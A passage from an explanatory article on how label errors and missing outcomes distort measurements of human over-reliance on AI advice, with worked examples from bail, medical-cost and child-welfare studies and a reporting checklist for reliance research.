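The full method also failed when Guerdan and colleagues used a maximum anchor, which assumes that some group is certain to have the outcome. Neither dataset had such a group. In the insurance data, the highest estimated risk was about 85%. A researcher who assumed this risk was 100% would conclude that even perfect labels missed about 15% of cases.

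### From prediction models to reliance rates

The method corrects prediction models but does not calculate how often people followed right or wrong advice. To calculate that, a researcher also needs the initial decision, the advice and the final decision in each case, and has to state which potential outcome makes the advice right. The researcher then has to make the corrections separately for followed and rejected advice, because following the advice changes the decision, which may change the label's error rates.

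The medical-cost figures show why. Suppose that in all 1,000 disagreements in the running example, the AI recommends enrolling a patient the doctor had planned to leave out. The advice is right if the patient has high need, which enrolment does not change. Doctors follow the advice in 600 cases, where it is right 560 times, and reject it in 400, where it is right 240 times.

Scored against cost, the advice would on average look right in 512.8 of the 600 followed cases and 205.6 of the 400 rejected ones. The measured over-reliance rate would be 31% instead of 20%. Correcting the followed cases with the error rates for all patients gives (512.8 − 0.37 × 600)/0.25, or about 1,163 right switches out of 600, which is impossible. The rates for enrolled patients give the correct answer:

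(512.8 − 0.64 × 600) / (1 − 0.64 − 0.13) = 560

The rates for patients outside the programme similarly give 240 for the rejected cases, and the over-reliance rate is again 20%. If enrolment also improved patients' health, the researcher would have to estimate what their need would have been without it.

### Two strong assumptions

The method assumes that label errors are unrelated to a case's features once the true outcome and the decision are known. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can be unreasonable, including in the medical-cost data, and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ between groups.

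In the bail example, suppose the records contain every serious crime but only 60% of minor ones. If half of the misconduct without advice is minor, the records miss 20% of it. If the advice leads the judge to detain more people who would have committed serious crimes, minor offences might make up 60% of the remaining misconduct, and the records would miss 24%. The true gain would then be about 1 point, but a researcher who assumed that 20% was missing in both groups would report 2.5 points, even if both groups were supervised in the same way.

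An audit of easily available cases may give the wrong error rates for the cases that matter most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns harmful online content, warns that high-risk and widely seen items may be harder to label. If so, error rates from a convenience sample would be wrong for those items, and so would any correction that uses those rates.

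The other assumption is that nothing outside the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues say this is probably their most stringent assumption. Like the earlier assumption that outcomes are missing at random, it fails when a judge or doctor acts on useful information that the records lack. Randomising the advice avoids this problem, but the researcher still has to know how completely the records capture misconduct in each group.

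### A procedure for sensitivity analysis

When researchers can't establish the size of each error, they can calculate which combinations would change their conclusion. Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start with a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that still support it. The boundary between assumptions that support the conclusion and those that do not is the breakdown frontier. A study of overrides could proceed as follows:

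1. State the conclusion as a number, such as "more than half of the overrides were mistakes".
2. List the errors in the order in which they arose, and undo the last one first. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, compare this to peeling off layers. In bail records, the judge first selects whom to release and officials then miss some misconduct, so the correction for missed misconduct comes first.
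3. Choose a range for each error from audits, earlier research or expert knowledge. Allow different error rates for different decisions. Include false records as well as missed ones, especially if the outcome is rare.
4. Calculate the least favourable result for every combination.
5. Remove combinations that the data rule out, and mark where the conclusion fails.

In the earlier example of 100 defendants with identical files, the judge released 60, six of whom had recorded misconduct, and detained 40 against the AI's advice. Suppose the records miss a share u of misconduct, and the odds of misconduct can differ between detained and released people by at most a factor of Γ. The table gives the largest possible number of correct overrides out of 40, so the conclusion fails wherever that number is 20 or more.

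| Misconduct missed (u) | Γ = 1 | Γ = 3 | Γ = 5 | Γ = 7 | Γ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| 20% | 5 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 23 |
| 40% | 7 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 26 |
| 60% | 10 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 30 |

For example, if the records miss 40% of misconduct, the true rate among released people is 10%/0.6, or 16.7%, and the odds are one to five. A Γ of 5 then allows even odds among detained people, which makes 20 of the 40 overrides correct. The frontier is the line Γ = 9 − 10u. The stronger conclusion that at least 60% of the overrides were mistakes holds only up to a Γ of 6, even with complete records.

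A researcher can identify a single smallest combination of the two errors only by putting both on a common scale. Smith and colleagues do this with the multi-bias E-value, which is how strong each of several equally strong biases would have to be for them to explain away a result together. In the bail example, missed misconduct alone would have to make the true rate five times the recorded one to reverse the conclusion, and selection alone would need a Γ of 9. Together, a factor of 2.7 for each is enough, and at that factor the records would miss 63% of misconduct. Smith and colleagues caution that real biases are unlikely to be equally strong, so the full grid is more informative. Their own formulas apply to risk ratios and would need further work for differences such as a one-point change in error rates.

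The frontier also has a margin of error. Six cases among 60 people are compatible with a recorded misconduct rate of up to about 20%, and at that rate a Γ of 4 would reverse the conclusion even with complete records. Masten and Poirier recommend reporting a lower confidence limit for the whole frontier.

Additional data can rule out some combinations. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) combines this approach with the breakdown frontier. In the earlier example, data from a more lenient judge put the number of correct overrides between six and 16. If the records miss the same share u of misconduct for both judges, these limits become 6/(1 − u) and 6/(1 − u) + 10. The new limits rule out the whole column for Γ = 1. When the records miss 20% of misconduct, the upper limit is 17.5 correct overrides. Apart from chance variation, the conclusion now fails only if the records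 miss at least 40% of misconduct and Γ is at least 9 − 10u.

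## Judging what a published reliance study shows

Most people encounter reliance research as a single claim: people over-rely on AI, a new interface fixes this, AI improves decisions, or human overrides worsen a good algorithm's results. Each claim is vulnerable to different measurement errors, and readers can check for many of them with a few numbers from the paper.

### "People over-rely at rate x"

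A reader first needs to know the study's formula for over-reliance, because different formulas can give rates of 4% and 47% for the same behaviour. The reader then needs to know how many of the AI's apparent mistakes were real.

If people follow right advice more often than wrong advice, random label errors always make the measured over-reliance rate too high. Such errors can therefore produce a finding that people often over-rely, but not a finding that they rarely do.

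Suppose a paper reports an over-reliance rate of 30% and a RAIR of 60%, and the AI appears wrong in 10% of disagreement cases. If 3% of the labels are wrong at random, about 28% of the AI's apparent mistakes are label errors. With w as that share:

True over-reliance rate ≈ (measured rate − w × RAIR) / (1 − w)

This gives (30 − 0.28 × 60)/0.72, or about 18%. When a paper doesn't give enough detail to calculate w, a reader can estimate it by dividing the label error rate by the AI's apparent error rate. The result, here 3/10 or 30%, is slightly too high.

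Other errors can make the measured rate too high or too low. If the labels repeat the AI's mistakes, those mistakes are not counted, and the rate will be too low if they are the ones people tend to miss. In the knee X-ray experiment by Baltay and colleagues, the rate fell when a panel's labels replaced the public ones. When outcomes exist only for cases decided one way, the measured rate can be 0% or 100% whatever people do.

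If a question has no correct answer, no study can establish an over-reliance rate, but researchers can still measure how much the advice influences people. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, did this with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to over 70% of applicants. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

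A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. This is evidence against the claim that the officers simply followed the scores. It doesn't show that they were right to give the scores so little weight, or what they would have done without them.

### "This interface reduces over-reliance"

In the running example, people switch to right advice 70% of the time and to wrong advice 20% of the time, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. Suppose researchers test two new interfaces. Interface A makes people follow right advice less often but changes nothing else, while interface B halves true over-reliance.

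| | Original interface | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True over-reliance rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Measured over-reliance rate | 35% | 29% | 28% |
| True RAIR | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Measured RAIR | 69% | 49% | 68% |
| True final accuracy | 72% | 56% | 74% |
| Measured final accuracy | 67.6% | 54.8% | 69.2% |

If a paper reported only over-reliance, the two interfaces would look almost equally good. But RAIR and accuracy both fall sharply with interface A and hardly change with interface B.

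The measured over-reliance rate falls with interface A because 80 of the 260 cases scored "AI wrong" are really cases of right advice. Those 80 cases make up 31% of the total, so:

Change in measured over-reliance = 0.69 × change in true over-reliance + 0.31 × change in true RAIR

An interface that improved both rates could therefore appear to have no effect. If it cut true over-reliance from 20% to 10% and raised RAIR from 70% to 92.5%, true accuracy would rise from 72% to 92%, but measured over-reliance would stay at 35%.

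Chance variation makes over-reliance even less informative. With 1,000 independent disagreement cases per group, the margin of error for a difference in measured over-reliance is about eight percentage points, so the fall would not be statistically significant for either interface. The margin for a difference in accuracy is about four points, so the study would easily detect the harm from interface A but would probably miss the two-point benefit of interface B.

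Accuracy alone is not enough either. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that two interfaces can look equally effective when one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less often. If a paper doesn't report the reliance rates, readers can often reconstruct them from the basic identities in that work. For a task with two possible answers:

Share of cases in which people follow right advice = (AI accuracy + final accuracy + share of advice followed − 1) / 2

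In the running example, this is (0.80 + 0.72 + 0.60 − 1)/2, or 56% of cases. Dividing by the AI's accuracy of 80% gives a RAIR of 70%. People follow advice in 60% of cases, so they follow wrong advice in 60% − 56% = 4% of cases. Dividing that by the 20% of cases with wrong advice gives an over-reliance rate of 20%. All three inputs must cover the same cases. If the labels contain errors, the reconstructed rates will too.

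### A check on the hotel-review experiment

The hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues is a good test because only the reviews labelled genuine can have wrong labels.

The published finding is that highlighting influential words raised RAIR by about nine percentage points and measured over-reliance by about two.

The rest is a calculation, not a finding. Suppose some of the eight reviews on which the AI appeared wrong were fakes that it had correctly called deceptive. The calculation also assumes that people disagreed with the advice equally often on every review, that they switched to correct advice at the published rates, and that all other labels were correct.

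| Wrong labels among the eight apparent AI mistakes | Over-reliance, plain advice | Over-reliance, highlighted words | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (published result) | 28.1% | 30.6% | +2.4 |
| 1 | 27.9% | 29.4% | +1.4 |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.8% | +0.1 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 25.6% | −1.7 |

The rise in RAIR comes from the other eight reviews, so these label errors would not affect it. The change in over-reliance is less certain, since two wrong labels would remove it and three would reverse it. A designer could cite this experiment as modest evidence that highlighting makes people follow correct advice more often, but not as evidence about how highlighting affects over-reliance.

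In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. Wrong labels could account for some of this disagreement, but so could differences in tasks, participants and definitions. The review doesn't record how accurate each study's labels were, so we can't tell from it how much each of these factors contributed.

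### "People decide better with AI"

Random label errors seldom reverse a difference in accuracy, so the greater danger is labels that share the AI's mistakes.

In any task with two possible answers, each percentage point of wrong labels can shift the measured difference between two groups by at most two points, whatever caused the errors. If a study reports a gain of six points, label errors could have turned a loss into that gain only if more than 3% of the labels are wrong.

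In the knee X-ray experiment, students' accuracy, scored against the public labels, rose by 4.9 points with the AI. Two wrong labels among the 50 images could shift that result by up to eight points, enough to reverse it. Scoring the images that the panel considered clear against the panel's labels reduced the gain by only one point, so if the panel was right, the worst case did not occur on those images. A hospital would still need better labels before relying on a gain of this size.

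To judge what a reliance study shows, readers need to know whether the people who supplied the labels saw the AI's output and whether the AI was trained on labels from the same source. For decisions such as bail, they also need the number of people released and detained in each group, because a lower misconduct rate among released people may simply mean that judges detained more people.

"Better with AI" can also mean better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Dyevre describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted re-offending. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendations were more accurate than those who did not, but considerably less accurate than the algorithm. A paper should therefore report the AI's accuracy on the same cases.

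Studies that find no benefit need the same scrutiny. Dyevre calls the Dane County trial reasonably powered and concludes from its null result that risk scores are far from transforming criminal justice. That conclusion is fair, although the trial could have missed a small gain.

### "Human overrides make the algorithm worse"

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* presents this claim to a general audience, with examples from medicine, airport security and banking. The evidence from bail decisions is more mixed. The table below compares Angelova and colleagues' study of a mid-Atlantic city with Ben-Michael and colleagues' study of Dane County.

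| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | A points system developed and updated for the city | The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system that many counties use |
| What counts as release | Leaving jail before trial, including by paying bail | Receiving a signature bond, even if the person stays in jail |
| Misconduct | A missed court date or a new arrest, combined | Missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, each analysed separately |
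| Comparison | Each judge against the algorithm at that judge's release rate | The judges against the PSA's actual recommendations |
| Estimator | Extrapolation across 62 judges | Randomised advice, with bounds for the PSA alone |
| Relative cost of errors | Not needed for the main result | Affects which does better overall |
| Main result | 90% of judges have a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm | The PSA alone produces more false positives |

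Many defendants would fall into different categories under the studies' definitions. In the city, 83% of defendants left jail before trial, and judges had set monetary conditions at the first hearing for 37% of those released. About 31% of all the city's defendants (0.83 × 0.37) therefore count as released in the city but would count as receiving cash bail under Dane County's definition.

The judges also had different information. Angelova and colleagues report that the city's judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes and almost never included a prosecutor. In Dane County, judges could hear from the defendant and the lawyers. The Dane County judges may have had more chance to learn something useful that the algorithm lacked, although neither study tests this.

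The comparison at equal release rates may matter most. Both headline results can be true of the same judges and algorithm, as in this hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, 250 of whom would commit misconduct if released.

| | Released | False negatives | False positives | All errors | Misconduct among released people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 750 | 150 | 150 | 300 | 20% |
| Algorithm at its own cutoff | 640 | 100 | 210 | 310 | 16% |
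| Algorithm at the judges' release rate | 750 | 135 | 135 | 270 | 18% |

At its own cutoff, the algorithm recommends bail more often than the judges set it and produces 60 more false positives. With the cutoff adjusted so that as many people are released as under the judges, it produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than they do. A study like the one in Dane County would report that the algorithm was too harsh, while a study like the one in the city would report that the judges chose the wrong people.

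The release rates in this example resemble those in Dane County, where the PSA was much stricter than the judges. In the city, the algorithm and the judges were about equally strict overall.

Equal release rates also make it unnecessary to decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If two decision-makers release the same number of people, the one with 15 fewer false negatives must also have 15 fewer false positives. But a county that adopts an algorithm also adopts its cutoff, unless officials change it. The Dane County comparison therefore describes what would happen if the county followed the PSA as it stands, while the city comparison describes how well the algorithm ranks people by risk.

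### What the two bail studies leave open

The example shows only that the two findings could be compatible. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not adjust the PSA to the judges' release rate, so we don't know whether it ranks defendants better than Dane County's judges do. In the city, the judges always saw the algorithm's recommendations, so we don't know how they would have decided alone. Nobody has tested both algorithms in the same court.

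Both studies also depend on outcomes that nobody observed. In the city, slightly more than half of all overrides were detentions against the algorithm's advice, and none of those has a recorded outcome. The 90% figure relies on extrapolating these missing outcomes. The Dane County bounds require fewer assumptions but leave some comparisons undecided.

Other evidence suggests a narrower conclusion than "overrides make the algorithm worse". Dyevre reports that Rambachan reanalysed the bail data of Kleinberg and colleagues with weaker assumptions about judges' aims. Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how policymakers valued the outcomes.

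A judge may also override an algorithm to make decisions fairer rather than more accurate. Angelova and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often judges released white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. The less accurate judges were therefore probably not giving up accuracy to reduce racial disparities.

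The study's dollar estimates also differ in reliability. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, saving $2.8 million. They calculate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits, without raising the misconduct rate. A city should not release everyone on the basis of the larger figure, because it depends on the estimate that detained people were lower-risk than released people, which is the least certain part of the analysis.

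### When an organisation acts on the result

A manager who reads that overrides are usually mistakes may tell staff to follow the tool. If the study scored decisions against a poor proxy, following the tool can make decisions worse while the recorded results improve.

Suppose child-welfare workers override a tool that rated 100 families as low-risk and investigate them all. In 20 of the families a child is suffering serious abuse, but only eight of those children later enter care, and no other children do. The county considers a missed case of abuse ten times as bad as a needless investigation. If a study uses placement in care as its measure of abuse, following the tool would appear to have avoided 92 needless investigations and missed eight cases, which count as 80, so the overrides look like a mistake. Following the tool would actually have avoided 80 needless investigations and missed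 20 cases, which count as 200, so the overrides were right.

Research on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County suggests that such overrides can be valuable. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward for investigation, from 20% with the algorithm alone to 9%.

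Staff may follow a recommendation even when no one orders them to. In Kentucky, judges already had risk predictions when a new policy in 2011 recommended against money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no recorded risk factors, so judges learned little from the risk level. The share of decisions that set no money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the consequences of mistakes for judges because they can share the blame. If staff respond in the same way to a tool with a poorly chosen target, they may follow it against their own better judgement.

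Compliance can also hide the harm. If workers stop investigating families with low scores, the county will no longer discover the abuse those investigations would have found. The tool's record may then look better because fewer known cases contradict its scores.

An organisation should therefore check the target before it sets a compliance goal. It should keep reviewing both the overrides and a random sample of the cases in which staff followed the tool. A limit on overrides would restrict both the more and the less accurate judges in the mid-Atlantic city, since the two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often.

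### A reporting checklist

The following table lists what a paper should report so that readers can check its claims. Some items apply only when outcomes are missing or when the study compares people with an algorithm.

| What to report | Details to include | What readers can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Target and label | What people were trying to achieve, and which recorded answer or event stands in for it | Whether an apparent mistake could be a correct decision about a different target |
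| Decision behind the outcome | Whether "correct" refers to what happens with or without the intervention | Whether a successful intervention could make a correct warning look false |
| Source of the labels | Who supplied them, what they saw, and whether the AI learned from the same source | Whether the labels and the AI could share mistakes |
| Label quality | The error rate in a random audit, with its margin of error, separately for followed and rejected advice | How far wrong labels could shift each result |
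| Disputed cases | How many there were, and how researchers decided to treat them before seeing participants' decisions | Whether the treatment of these cases produced the result |
| Design | Whether people decided before seeing the advice, and how researchers chose the cases | Whether switching is observable, and whether the AI was wrong unusually often |
| Counts | Cases with right and wrong advice, followed and rejected, for each group | The reliance rates under any definition |
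| Main measures | The over-reliance rate with its formula, RAIR, final accuracy and the AI's accuracy on the same cases | Whether an interface improved judgement or only changed how often people followed advice |
| Missing outcomes | How many are missing for each combination of advice and decision | Which overrides nobody can score directly |
| Method for missing outcomes | The assumptions, the evidence for them, and the range of results without them | How much of the conclusion comes from the data |
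| Comparison with an algorithm | Its cutoff, its release or approval rate, and the results when that rate matches people's | Whether the algorithm ranks cases better or is only stricter or more lenient |
| Costs | The relative cost of each kind of error, and the range over which the conclusion holds | Whether readers with other values would reach the same conclusion |
| Sensitivity | The smallest combination of label errors and missing outcomes that would reverse the conclusion | Whether plausible errors could overturn the result |
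| Data | Each case's advice, decisions and label, with identifying details removed | Whether the result holds when other researchers correct the labels |
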